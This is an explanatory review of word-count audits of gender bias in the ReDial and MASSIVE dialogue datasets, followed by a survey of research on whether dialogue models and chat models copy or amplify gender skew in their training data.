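The classification of other words on the lists is debatable. "Hero" (197) counts as masculine, although the auditors note that people may use it for anyone. "Cry" (159) counts as feminine and "intense" (157) as masculine, but in ReDial either could describe a film's effect on its audience. The counts are not enough to say confidently that ReDial's implicit wording leans either way.

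### List length and repeated speakers

Even with an agreed set of words, an even split is a doubtful baseline, because the lists together have about 119 masculine entries and 76 feminine ones. Subtracting AVA's 26 and 18 leaves 93 and 58, so about 62% of the remaining entries are masculine. This figure is approximate because a few words, such as "emotional", are on both lists. If all the entries were equally common in English, one would expect about 62% of the hits to be masculine too, which is more than ReDial's 54%.

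Some entries are more common than others, so 62% is not the right baseline either. A better one would be the frequency of the same words in a large sample of ordinary conversation, ideally about films. The auditors recognised that the lists were uneven and planned to correct for this by using relative frequencies, but the figure of 18.87 comes from the raw counts.

The test also assumes that the hits are independent, but many of ReDial's workers took part repeatedly. A worker who habitually writes "this guy" adds a masculine hit each time, and two people discussing the same film may both call it "cute". Such repetition makes the evidence weaker than 2,472 independent hits would be. If the hits held only as much information as 500 independent ones, the chi-square value would fall to about 3.8, just short of significance.

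The audit does not count how many workers used more masculine than feminine words and how many did the reverse. The workers' identification numbers would allow such a count, with each person counted once.

### Dogs in MASSIVE

MASSIVE has 54 masculine hits and 12 feminine ones (chi-square 26.73), which appears to be a much clearer result, but 25 of the 54 are the word "dog", which is on the political list because crowdworkers rated it masculine. Seaborn and colleagues think the mentions of dogs may be meaningful. They point to a long association of dogs with masculinity and cats with femininity, and ask why cats are so rare in the commands when US pet ownership figures would suggest about ten mentions.

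A command about a dog is weak evidence of bias towards men. Without "dog", 29 of the 41 hits (71%) are masculine. About 61% of the remaining dictionary entries are masculine, and with so few hits the difference could easily be chance.

The auditors also compared the two datasets and concluded that MASSIVE has the stronger masculine lean, which does not fit their idea that a newer dataset might be less biased. But in their discussion they suggest that ReDial may have the stronger masculine bias, because it is older or because conversations about films are more gendered. Their own figures show a larger share of masculine hits in MASSIVE. ReDial does have more gendered language overall, with the remaining listed words making up about 0.18% of its text, compared with 0.06% of MASSIVE's.

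### Why context matters, and what others have made of AVA

Counting words from the 2011 hiring list can also mislead in job advertisements, the setting for which researchers made the list. In *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024) criticise the common practice of counting these words without regard to context. For example, "a competitive member" describes the person an employer wants, while "competitive remuneration" describes the pay, but a simple count treats both as masculine.

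As an alternative, Dikshit and colleagues used a language model to group sentences from 6,031 academic job advertisements by meaning. They called the three groups agentic (assertive and independent), communal (caring and cooperative) and balanced. This method takes account of the words around "competitive", but the groups overlapped, and the researchers still decided which was which by counting the masculine and feminine words from the hiring list in each.

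People could read a random sample of the dictionary matches in ReDial and record whether each word describes a person, a film or something else, and, if it describes a person, that person's gender. Seaborn and colleagues read the words in context, but used what they found to remove whole words rather than label individual uses. Labelling several hundred uses of "cute", "hero" and "intense" would show more about how speakers in ReDial describe women and men than another dictionary count.

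The auditors describe AVA as small and tied to the two dictionaries and two datasets it came from, and they want gender-diverse groups of people to help extend it. They do not necessarily recommend deleting its words, since some may be gendered in ways that are easy to miss. "Quiet", for instance, may be a neutral request about volume or a rude order to an assistant with a female voice.

*Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), a paper about pronouns and ChatGPT, cites the audit, but published studies that reuse or criticise the AVA word list are hard to find.

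## Does ReDial mention men more often than women?

Yes, ReDial's messages contain about five masculine pronouns for every two feminine ones. This result is more reliable than any of the 2023 audit's findings on implicit wording, because "he" and "she" are rarely ambiguous. The audit also counted more masculine than feminine nouns and first names, but many of the words it included have little to do with men or women.

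Seaborn and colleagues made these counts in Study 2, where they looked for masculine-as-norm language, which means mentioning men more often than women, as if men were the default. They used the same software as in Study 1, with four new word lists.

### Where the word lists came from

The pronoun list has 49 entries, which the language researchers Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy gathered in 2022 from academic and community sources. Besides "he", "she" and "they", it includes neopronouns such as "ze", which some people use instead of "he" or "she".

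Two lists cover gender-marked words, whose meaning includes a gender, such as "husband" or "policewoman". Dinan and colleagues published one, which has 222 pairs like "countryman" and "countrywoman". Volunteers on the code-sharing site GitHub made the other, the Gendered Words Dataset. They took 6,244 words for kinds of people from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and labelled each one masculine, feminine, neutral or other.

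The first names also come from Dinan and colleagues, whose list covers Americans born from 1880 to 2018. The auditors used 22,609 of these names and treated a name as neutral if at least one man and one woman had it.

Dinan and colleagues say in their paper that they used word lists from earlier research to mark the words. According to the audit, crowdworkers labelled them, and 67% of those workers were men, but this seems to be a mix-up. On the dataset's page, the 67% describes people who wrote sentences for another part of the collection.

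They also warned against relying on such lists. A list can't distinguish words about the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed, and it misses words that are gendered only in context, such as "bag" in "old bag". In one ReDial conversation in Hugging Face's preview, a worker greets another with "happy 2018 buddy". Study 1 counted "buddy" as masculine, but here the worker is using it to address a partner, not to mention someone else.

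### What the auditors counted

The table gives the masculine and feminine hits in ReDial and MASSIVE. The shares leave out neutral words.

| | ReDial: masculine | ReDial: feminine | Masculine share | MASSIVE: masculine | MASSIVE: feminine | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 3,501 | 1,411 | 71% | 71 | 50 | 59% |
| Marked words (Dinan and colleagues) | 6,693 | 3,154 | 68% | 185 | 243 | 43% |
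| Marked words (Gendered Words Dataset) | 6,180 | 2,875 | 68% | 256 | 209 | 55% |
| First names | 49,909 | 15,528 | 76% | 3,328 | 3,554 | 48% |

ReDial also has 6,426 neutral or ambiguous pronouns and 24,748 neutral names. (The paper's summary tables differ from its text in places. They give 6,691 masculine marked words instead of 6,693, and they swap ReDial's feminine and neutral names. The figures in the text match the published significance tests.)

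### Why the pronouns are the best evidence

Masculine pronouns occur about once in every three ReDial conversations and feminine ones about once in every eight. Few of these matches are likely to be errors. English speakers sometimes write "he" about someone whose gender they don't know, but those uses aren't errors here because the auditors were looking for that habit.

A few talkative workers are also unlikely to have produced this result. The chi-square statistic is 889, compared with 18.87 for the implicit wording. At the same 71% share, the result would still be significant even if the 4,912 gendered pronouns held only as much information as 22 independent ones. Different workers wrote the training and test splits, and masculine pronouns make up 71% of the gendered pronouns in the first and 77% in the second.

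The exact share is less certain than the direction of the imbalance, because one person can account for many pronouns. In one conversation in the Hugging Face preview, a seeker wants to take an elderly grandmother to the cinema, and the two workers refer to her as "she" or "her" seven times. Those seven pronouns are about 0.5% of all the feminine pronouns in ReDial. People in these conversations also talk about their families, not just actors and directors.

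The neutral pronouns are harder to interpret. Seaborn and colleagues call the large number of them a positive sign for inclusive language, but add that they could not separate singular from plural "they". In the preview, a recommender suggests *Ted* and *Ted 2* and adds "you should watch them", meaning the films. MASSIVE has the same problem with questions about emails. Unless someone reads the sentences, we cannot tell from the 6,426 hits how often workers avoided naming a gender.

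The neopronoun counts, 112 in ReDial and eight in MASSIVE, are unreliable. The auditors checked by hand and found that many of the hits were typing errors or short forms such as "em" for "them".

### Actors, heroes and Stephen King

The marked-word totals partly repeat the pronoun count, so they add less evidence than they appear to. Seaborn and colleagues exclude pronouns when they name the most frequent marked words, so the word lists must include at least some pronouns. If Dinan and colleagues' list includes all the counted pronouns, subtracting them leaves 3,192 masculine and 1,743 feminine occurrences, and the masculine share falls from 68% to 65%.

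"Actor" and "actors" account for another 749 masculine hits. Many people now use "actor" for women too, although it is common to label the word masculine, as the list does. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), a study of bias in language models, also pairs "actor" with "actress". Without "actor" and "actors", the masculine share is 58%.

"Guy" (300) and "hero" (197) are also doubtful because they can refer to anyone. So is "king" (163), which the auditors say mostly refers to famous restaurants, places and people. In the preview, for instance, a worker recommends "another Stephen King story". Without these three words, masculine and feminine hits are almost even, at 1,783 and 1,743.

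That last figure understates the audit's case because it drops every doubtful masculine word and keeps all the feminine ones, and some of the "guys" and "heroes" were surely men. Still, it shows that the noun count could not support the audit's conclusion without the pronouns.

The volunteers' list includes "Tom" as a gender-marked word. "Tom" occurs 439 times in ReDial, and the auditors think it refers partly to celebrities. Most of these hits are therefore probably mentions of real men, but they should be counted with the names. Removing them lowers the masculine share only from 68% to 67%.

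Comparing words that have an exact counterpart avoids some of these problems. The audit's published word counts allow three such comparisons in ReDial:

| | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" / "woman" | 365 | 141 | 72% |
| "boy" / "girl" | 152 | 229 | 40% |
| "son" / "daughter" | 143 | 207 | 41% |

"Man" outnumbers "woman" by almost the same ratio as masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones, though some of the hits may be exclamations ("man, that was good"). Among words for children, the feminine ones are more common. Seaborn and colleagues contrast ReDial's men, husbands and kings with its girls, and suggest that calling women "girls" may infantilise them. Some of the 229 mentions of girls may be of this kind. But "daughter" outnumbers "son" by a similar margin, so many of the girls may be children in the workers' families or in the films.

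### "Great" as a man's name

Names show the largest masculine skew, but they are the weakest evidence. The list counts "great" as a masculine name, and the word occurs 14,330 times in ReDial, an average of more than once per conversation. In the preview, workers use it to praise films such as *The Shining* and to answer a greeting. Without it, the masculine count falls to 35,579, and the masculine share of gendered names falls from 76% to 70%.

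Seaborn and colleagues noticed this and reported the number, along with 1,604 hits for "Awesome", which counts as a neutral name. But they left both words in and did not make a list like AVA for the names. They treat such words as a further layer of implicit gendered language, though "*The Shining* is also great" doesn't seem to imply anything about men.

Even the 70% figure is unreliable. The software found about 90,000 names in ReDial, including neutral ones, or one word in 15. That would be eight names per conversation, even though ReDial stores film titles as codes, so most of the hits are probably ordinary words. Some of these may be counted as feminine. "Hope", for example, is a woman's name and occurs 3,028 times, but the audit does not report how the list classifies it. If it counts as feminine, removing it too would raise the masculine share back to 74%.

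The rule for neutral names makes matters worse because it ignores proportions. A name that belonged to 10,000 women and one man counts as neutral, so a single unusual case or clerical error can remove a common name from the masculine or feminine count. Rare names, such as "Great", are more likely to stay.

A better count would use software that recognises names from the surrounding sentence, and so would count one name in "Tom Hanks was great". But this software can have a gender skew too. Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2020), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested such software on 139 years of American baby names and found that it missed a larger share of female names than of male names. A recount could therefore make the share of men's names in ReDial look larger than it is, unless someone checked a sample by hand.

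### Mothers and wives in MASSIVE

MASSIVE has no clear lean towards men. The difference between its 71 masculine and 50 feminine pronouns is just short of statistically significant (p = 0.056). With so few pronouns, the result is consistent with anything from an even split to about two-thirds masculine. The masculine share is lower than ReDial's by more than chance would normally produce, assuming the pronouns are independent.

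The marked words are more often feminine on Dinan and colleagues' list and more often masculine on the volunteers' list. "Mom" accounts for 63 of the 243 feminine hits on Dinan and colleagues' list, and without it the count is 185 masculine to 180 feminine. The volunteers' list apparently lacks "mom", since its most frequent words in MASSIVE are "amazon" (33) and "tom" (32), and "mom" would rank above both.

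After the auditors removed the assistants' names Alexa, Siri and Olly, feminine names had 226 more hits than masculine names, out of 6,882. A couple of ordinary words could produce a gap that small. For example, people often give assistants dates, and "April" and "June" are also women's names.

Seaborn and colleagues suggest that MASSIVE's lean towards feminine words may be a subtle masculine bias. The most frequent feminine words are "mom" (63), "wife" (15), "mother" (15), "lady" (13) and "sister" (12), so women appear largely as relatives. They connect this with conventional, heterosexual family roles, in which mothers do most of the caring and women are expected to do more of the socialising. They suggest that anyone, including women, may write these assumptions into commands without noticing.

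The counts are compatible with the auditors' reading, with "mom" and "mother" occurring 78 times and "dad" and "papa" 21 times. But a command to call one's mother shows only that the writer thought of her as someone to call. If family roles matter, the commands should also differ in content, with mothers appearing more in requests about meals or childcare, say, and fathers in requests about money or repairs. If people ask the assistant to do the same things with "mom" and "dad", the case for that reading is much weaker.

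The evidence would also be weaker if a few people wrote most of the "mom" commands, or if most were responses to the same few prompts. Anyone could check this using MASSIVE's worker IDs and request types. If men wrote most of the "wife" commands, the use of that word may simply reflect who took part.

More generally, the auditors interpret opposite results in the same way. They take both the larger number of masculine words in ReDial and the larger number of feminine words in MASSIVE as signs of masculine bias. Both interpretations could be correct, but then counting words does not test for masculine bias, and the evidence has to come from the content of the sentences about women and men.

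### The workers, their habits or the films?

ReDial could mention men more often because of who wrote it. Its writers were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their gender is unknown. Among the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote sentences for Dinan and colleagues, 67% said they were men and 18% said they were women. If men talk more about men, a similar imbalance among ReDial's writers might explain some of the skew. The agreement between the training and test splits does not rule this out, because men could have written most of both.

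Word counts in ReDial are weak evidence that its workforce was not almost entirely male. "Husband" occurs 191 times, while "wife" is missing from the published list of frequent words, whose lowest count is 141. Most people who mention their own husband are women, but some of the occurrences may come from plot descriptions.

Habits of speech are another possible cause. *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) compared the contexts in which different words appear, using more than 630 billion words of English. It found that people use "person" and "people" more like words for men than like words for women. Someone with this habit might assume that an unnamed director is a man.

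That habit can have only a limited effect in ReDial, though, because workers mostly discuss films whose actors and characters have a known gender. The pronouns in MASSIVE lean less towards men, which is some evidence against a strong general habit. Dinan and colleagues also labelled Image Chat, a set of conversations about photographs, and 72% of its examples about a man or a woman were about men. That is evidence for such a habit, but the photographs may have shown more men.

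The simplest explanation is the films themselves. When workers write "he" or "she", they probably often mean an actor, a character or a director, and most of those are men. The auditors' counts do not measure who appears in the films, since two people could tag five films with all-female casts without writing "she". Titles are usually stored as codes, though some appear as ordinary text, such as "@Christmas Vacation", which one worker in the preview typed by hand.

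Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC Annenberg) found that women and girls had 30.6% of the speaking roles in 1,100 top films from 2007 to 2017, just before workers wrote most of ReDial. They also count leads and co-leads. At San Diego State University, Lauzen (2018), in *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World*, counted women in the 100 highest-grossing films of 2017 in the United States, and Lauzen (2019) did the same for 2018. The figure for women's share of protagonists in 2018 comes from a later edition of the report (San Diego State University, 2026).

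| Women and girls as a share of | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonists (San Diego State University) | 24% | 31% |
| Films with a female lead or co-lead (USC Annenberg) | 33% | 39% |
| Speaking characters (Lauzen) | 34% | 35% |
| Major characters (Lauzen) | 37% | 36% |

The gender gap is far wider among directors. Women were 7.3% of the 109 directors of 2017's top films, according to USC Annenberg research reported by the Women's Media Center.

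In ReDial, 29% of the gendered pronouns are feminine, close to the 30.6% of speaking roles held by women. A mixture of references to actors and directors could give almost the same figure. If four-fifths of the pronouns referred to actors or characters, 33% of them female, and one-fifth to directors, 7% of them female, the expected feminine share would be 0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 7% ≈ 28%. The workers could therefore have produced this imbalance simply by talking about existing films, without favouring men themselves.

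The match gives some support to that explanation, but it could be a coincidence. The figures used for comparison depend on definitions. In 2017, for example, women made up 24% of protagonists, while 33% of films had a female lead or co-lead. ReDial's workers also discussed older films, such as *Carrie* from 1976, which these figures leave out. Women's share of protagonists was lower in some earlier years, at 16% in 2002 and 11% in 2011, so the films in ReDial may have had fewer women than the table suggests. Some of the pronouns also refer to grandmothers, husbands and children rather than to people in the films.

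How a developer should correct the skew depends on its cause. If workers describe films accurately, adding conversations about films with more women in them would help. If workers overlook the women in the films they discuss, the developer would also have to change what people write about each film.

Researchers could find out which explanation is right by using the film codes to look up each cast in another database, then checking whom each "he" and "she" refers to in conversations about films with a female lead. If the films explain the skew, "she" should be the more common pronoun for the leading characters and the actors who play them. If workers still wrote mainly about male co-stars and directors, the skew would come at least partly from the workers' choice of whom to mention.

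## Do dialogue models copy or amplify the gender skew they are trained on?

Older dialogue models amplified the gender skew in their training data. In the best-known experiment, about 73% of the gendered words in the training conversations were masculine, compared with about 88% in the model's replies. In newer chatbots, the direction of the skew varies. They often write about women more than men in stories about people at work, but they hardly ever choose a female character in stories about talking animals. The training data that researchers have been able to inspect does not explain why so many of the fictional workers are women.

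Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) reported the experiment in *Queens are Powerful too*. Much of the same team also published word lists that Seaborn and colleagues later used on ReDial.

### Six dialogue datasets

The team first counted gendered words such as "king" and "she" in the training sets of six dialogue datasets. The most skewed was LIGHT, a set of conversations that crowdworkers wrote while playing characters in a fantasy adventure game.

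| Dataset | Masculine share of gendered words | Gendered words per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73.4% | 9.4 |
| Reddit | 69.76% | 13.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 65.9% | 0.76 |
| Daily Dialog | 59.04% | 10.2 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53.45% | 20.7 |
| ConvAI2 | 50.05% | 12.8 |

ReDial was not among the six. Of its gender-marked words, 68% are masculine, which would put it close to Reddit, though that figure comes from a different word list.

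ConvAI2 shows that people paid to chat do not always write more about men. Its workers spoke as invented people, each with a short description called a persona. Most personas gave no gender, but those that did were split almost evenly, with 1,109 women and 1,048 men.

LIGHT's workers also had personas, but those were skewed from the start. Crowdworkers invented 258 male characters, 159 female ones, and 1,460 whose gender was unclear. The personas mentioned men 1,238 times and women 439 times, so 74% of these mentions were of men, almost the same share as in the finished dialogues.

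Some personas define women by their relationships to men. One persona is a wife who spends her days cooking and cleaning for her husband. In the dialogue that two workers wrote from this persona, she meets a merchant and talks about little except dust, and the merchant implies that cleaning is her job. Dinan and colleagues suspect that the medieval setting encouraged such writing, though the workers did not have to give a fantasy world the inequalities of the Middle Ages.

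Screening for offensive content missed some personas of this kind. Three people read every persona, and the researchers removed those that at least one reader flagged, just over 2%, along with the related dialogues. Nobody flagged the persona of a farmer's wife who calls herself loyal and loving but suspects that her husband stays with her only out of duty.

### Measuring amplification

The researchers then trained a model to write the next message in a LIGHT conversation. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, but very small by current standards. They trained it first on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on LIGHT.

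To test the model, they compared its replies with what the human players had written at the same points. They sorted the test examples by the gendered words in the human reply: 61% had none, 27% had only masculine words, 8% had only feminine words and 5% had both. Where the human had used only feminine words, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were still masculine. In one example, a character has just given her name as Abigail, and the model continues, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

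The 78% figure is not the best evidence of amplification, although it is the one people usually quote. The model's input did not include the human reply. If, regardless of the conversation, the model had used masculine words 73% of the time, as in its training data, it would have scored 73% in this group too.

A fairer comparison covers all the replies. The paper does not give this total, but the appendix to the version that Dinan and colleagues posted in 2019 has the numbers needed to estimate it, assuming that replies in the four groups are about equally long:

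masculine share = Σ (group's share of examples × rate of gendered words × masculine share in the group) / Σ (group's share of examples × rate of gendered words)

Masculine words make up an estimated 74% of the gendered words in the human replies, close to the 73.4% in the training set, and 88% in the model's replies. By the same estimate, masculine words were nearly twice as frequent in the model's replies as in the human ones, while feminine words were about a quarter less frequent. The amplification therefore came mainly from extra masculine words, such as "king" and "knight".

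One likely reason is how such models choose words. If "king" has a probability of 30% at some point in a conversation and "queen" 10%, a program that always picks the most likely word will write "king" every time, turning a ratio of three to one in the data into three to zero in the output. The researchers used beam search, which also favours likely words because it keeps only the few most probable versions of a reply as it generates them.

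### Did LIGHT cause the skew?

The appendix also has results for two models of the same kind that were not trained on LIGHT. One was trained only on Reddit, and the other on Reddit and then ConvAI2. These two and the LIGHT-trained model all generated replies to the same LIGHT conversations.

| Training | Masculine share where the human used only feminine words | Masculine share in all replies (estimate) |
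|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 53% | 74% |
| Reddit, then ConvAI2 | 52% | 71% |
| Reddit, then LIGHT | 78% | 88% |

This is good evidence that training on LIGHT made the replies more masculine, but the gender skew may not be the only cause, since LIGHT differs from ConvAI2 in nearly every other way, including its subject matter.

Masculine and feminine words were equally common in ConvAI2, yet 71% of the gendered words produced by the model trained on it were masculine. The model's earlier training on Reddit and the many male characters in the test conversations probably both contributed. Balancing a small dataset may do little if the model has already learned from a large unbalanced one.

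### Three corrections

Dinan's team tried three ways of reducing the skew, first separately and then together.

The simplest method was counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies each dialogue and replaces every gendered word on a list with its counterpart, so that "grandmother" becomes "grandfather" and "she" becomes "he". The model then trains on both the originals and the copies. This takes little effort, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences, and it misses gendered words that are not on the list, such as "hag" and "wench" in LIGHT.

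For the second correction, human annotators made an opposite-gender version of each gendered persona, turning a king into a queen and changing the relatives to match. Other workers wrote new characters. The researchers showed them examples such as a woman who explores unknown lands, and asked for "strong and diverse descriptions" without stereotypes. The workers still created three times as many men as women, so the team left out the new male characters and ended up with 646 female and 608 male characters overall. Workers then used the balanced personas to write 507 more dialogues. The researchers told them to assume that women and men in this world were equals.

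That result suggests that commissioning more conversations may not, by itself, repair ReDial. Asking for diversity was not enough, and the researchers had to control the balance themselves.

The third correction used control tokens and left the conversations unchanged. During training, the researchers attached a token to each input to show which of the four groups the human reply belonged to, for example "feminine words but no masculine ones". The model learned to associate each token with that kind of reply, so an operator can later steer the wording by choosing a token.

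The table shows what share of each model's gendered words are masculine. The last column is again an estimate from the published figures, and it includes replies where the human used both masculine and feminine words.

| | Human used only feminine words | Human used only masculine words | Human used neither | All replies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0% | 100% | – | 74% |
| Model without correction | 78% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
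| Swapped words | 56% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| New personas and dialogues | 72% | 86% | 82% | 83% |
| Control tokens | 3% | 98% | 69% | 77% |
| All three | 7% | 98% | 64% | 75% |

Adding the new dialogues alone had little effect, perhaps because they enlarged the dataset by only about 6%. Word swapping worked better and also cut the number of gendered words in the model's output by more than half. But 68% of the remaining gendered words were masculine, even though swapping had almost perfectly balanced the listed masculine and feminine words in the LIGHT training data.

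Control tokens came out clearly ahead, but in a test that favored them. For each conversation, the model received the marker that matched the human reply, which indicated whether to use feminine words. A real assistant has no human reply to match, so its operator has to choose a setting.

Each setting has a drawback. When the researchers set the combined model to use both masculine and feminine words in every reply, about half of its gendered words were masculine, but gendered words made up about 9% of the text, roughly five times the human rate. The replies were also less similar to the human ones. When they set it to use neither, gendered words almost disappeared, and the replies matched the human ones slightly better than the uncorrected model's did.

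The researchers chose this neutral setting for their human evaluation, in which raters compared conversations with the combined model and with the uncorrected one. Raters found the two models equally engaging, but had more difficulty guessing the speaker's gender from the combined model's messages. An automatic classifier labelled 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the uncorrected model and 13.0% for the human players.

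The ratings suggest that removing gendered words does not make a chatbot dull, which was a reasonable worry. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because a character can talk only about dusting and cooking without using a gendered word.

### Changing one word in the input

In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020) criticize the work of Dinan's team for counting gendered words, which can treat a reasonable difference as bias. For example, someone who mentions an aunt should get a reply with "she" in it.

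Liu's team changed the input instead. They took messages from Twitter that contained a gendered word and made a copy of each with the counterpart, such as "she" for "he" or "heroine" for "hero". They then compared the replies to the two versions. On their definition, a model is fair on a given measure, such as how often its replies are offensive, if

average score of replies to the masculine versions = average score of replies to the feminine versions

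"Does Gender Matter? Towards Fairness in Dialogue Systems" tested two models trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. Each model replied to 300,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gendered words. The generative model wrote its replies word by word, while the retrieval model picked from 500,000 human-written messages. Software judged whether the replies were offensive, positive or negative, and counted words about careers ("office", "engineer") and families ("wedding", "parent").

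| Replies to | Generative model: masculine version | Generative model: feminine version | Retrieval model: masculine version | Retrieval model: feminine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Clearly positive | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| Clearly negative | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 22 | 35 | 138 | 147 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

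Every difference in the table fits a gender stereotype, and all are statistically significant except the one in the generative model's career words. With 300,000 pairs, though, even a tiny difference can be significant. The generative model's family words and negative replies stand out, each about 60% more common after the feminine version. Both models also gave less varied replies to the feminine versions.

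Liu and colleagues describe this as women receiving worse replies, but their test doesn't show that. In their own example, a user remarks that "he" or "she" has a cute laugh. The changed word refers to the person being discussed, and the user could be of any gender. The results are about how the models respond when users talk about women.

It is also unclear from these results whether the models copied the skew or amplified it, because Liu's team did not report how Twitter users themselves had replied to messages about women and men. The team did retrain the generative model after adding 1.6 million exchanges with the gendered words swapped, the same augmentation that Dinan's team used. The gap in offensive replies shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5, and the gap in family words nearly vanished. Skewed training data had therefore caused a good part of both gaps, unless the additional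 data helped in some other way.

As a side effect, the model's replies became blander. Family words fell from 22–35 per 1,000 replies to about 3, whichever version of the message the model received. The gap in positive replies doubled, but only to 0.2 points.

Their other correction changes the training objective. A dialogue model represents each word as a list of numbers, e, and normally adjusts these to reduce its prediction errors. Liu's team added a penalty for the distance between the numbers for each gendered word, w, and its counterpart, w′:

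total loss = prediction loss + k Σ ‖e(w) − e(w′)‖

Liu and colleagues set k, the strength of the penalty, to 0.5. After training, the model could barely tell "he" and "she" apart, and every difference in its replies fell to zero. This perfect score is misleading because the model has mostly lost the distinction between the two words. They warn that it tends to give the same reply to the male and female versions of a prompt and that its replies may become less varied. A film recommender built this way might give the same answer to a request for a film about a girl as to one about a boy.

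### From dialogues to web text

These were small models from 2019 and 2020 that learned conversation mostly from Twitter or Reddit. Today's assistants start from language models trained on a large part of the public web, so gender skew in web text now matters more than the skew in any dialogue dataset.

*Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* (2022) measured how similar the contexts of words are in web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in May 2017. It compared 30 words for people with 38 words for women and 36 words for men, on a scale where 1 means that two words always occur in the same contexts. Words for people scored 0.017 higher with words for men than with words for women, a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, which is a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

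The study also found that words for men were about equally close to traits people consider typical of men and traits they consider typical of women, while words for women were closer to the feminine traits. A chatbot that learned these patterns could treat a man as an ordinary person who could have any traits, and a woman as a special case, but the study did not test any chatbots.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the skew from training data into a model. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had published both the model, OLMo, and its training text, Dolma, which contains about three trillion word pieces. They searched Dolma for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with feminine words than with masculine ones. They then had the model continue neutral openings about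 each job and checked whether the text was about a woman or a man.

The base model, trained only to continue text, amplified the skew. Across occupations, the data was on average 25 percentage points from an even gender split, and the model's output was 35 points from one. Women's share was lower in the output than in the data in almost every sector, by around 7 points in architecture and engineering and 16 in farming, fishing and forestry.

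Some of this could come from the way the researchers counted. They counted individual gendered words in Dolma, but discarded any model output that contained both masculine and feminine words. If every passage had two gendered words, each independently having a 75% chance of being masculine, both would be masculine in 56% of passages and feminine in 6%. Discarding the mixed passages would leave 90% masculine, even without any amplification by the model. The effect is smaller in real passages, because most of the pronouns in a short text refer to the same person.

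### Why chat models started writing about women

Before releasing a base model as an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. After this training, OLMo's skew reversed, and the final version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations.

Copying cannot explain the reversal, since gendered words in the example answers were still 61% masculine. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the paired answers contributed. Both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned masculine, but the rejected ones had a larger average imbalance (20% compared with 13%). Training on pairs moves a model away from the rejected answers, so it can push the model towards mentioning women even when both sets of answers mention men more often. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining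 the model without the pairs.

Commercial models have also shifted from favoring male characters to favoring female ones. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for story openings about people in 106 occupations. They requested 75 per occupation from each model and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. GPT-2 XL, an older model without the additional training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories.

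Chen and colleagues ranked occupations from most female to most male in ten models. In all ten, the ranking matched people's beliefs about which jobs are feminine more closely than it matched American employment figures. The models had shifted nearly every job towards women but kept the jobs in much the same order.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o differ in much more than training on answers, so we can learn little about the cause by comparing them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared successive versions of one model, OLMo 3. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on pairs of answers, and 3.1 times after a final stage that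 rewards answers a program can check. If the base model had made a worker a woman half the time, the final version would do so about 76% of the time.

The increase over the base model is clear, but the uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap so much that the later stages may have added nothing to it. Stereotypes again persisted, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least likely.

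Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the 2.1 million example answers and found none. Feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones, a split of about 52 to 48, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly masculine. They did not examine the paired answers. In nearly all of the 84 occupations they considered, even the base version of OLMo 3 made workers female more often than American employment figures would suggest, whereas the base version of the first OLMo had leaned the other way. The studies used different prompts, so it is unclear how much the models themselves had changed.

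The stories included more women but still treated them differently from men. When the researchers specified the worker's gender, the additional training made stories about men considerably more varied in content. Stories about women became only slightly more varied at first, and after the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's.

How much chat models over-represent women depends on the test. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that four models modestly over-represented women on average across 41 occupations, with men concentrated in manual work. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gap of only about 2%, also in favour of women.

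### Talking animals

The lean towards women disappears when the character isn't human. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to finish a short story in which an animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. Across 23,800 stories about seven animals, the models used masculine pronouns for the animal in 40.6% and feminine pronouns in 2.2%. In the rest, they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

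About 1,300 people had earlier completed almost the same story, always with the river. They made the animal masculine in 39.8% of cases and feminine in 13.4%.

| | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |

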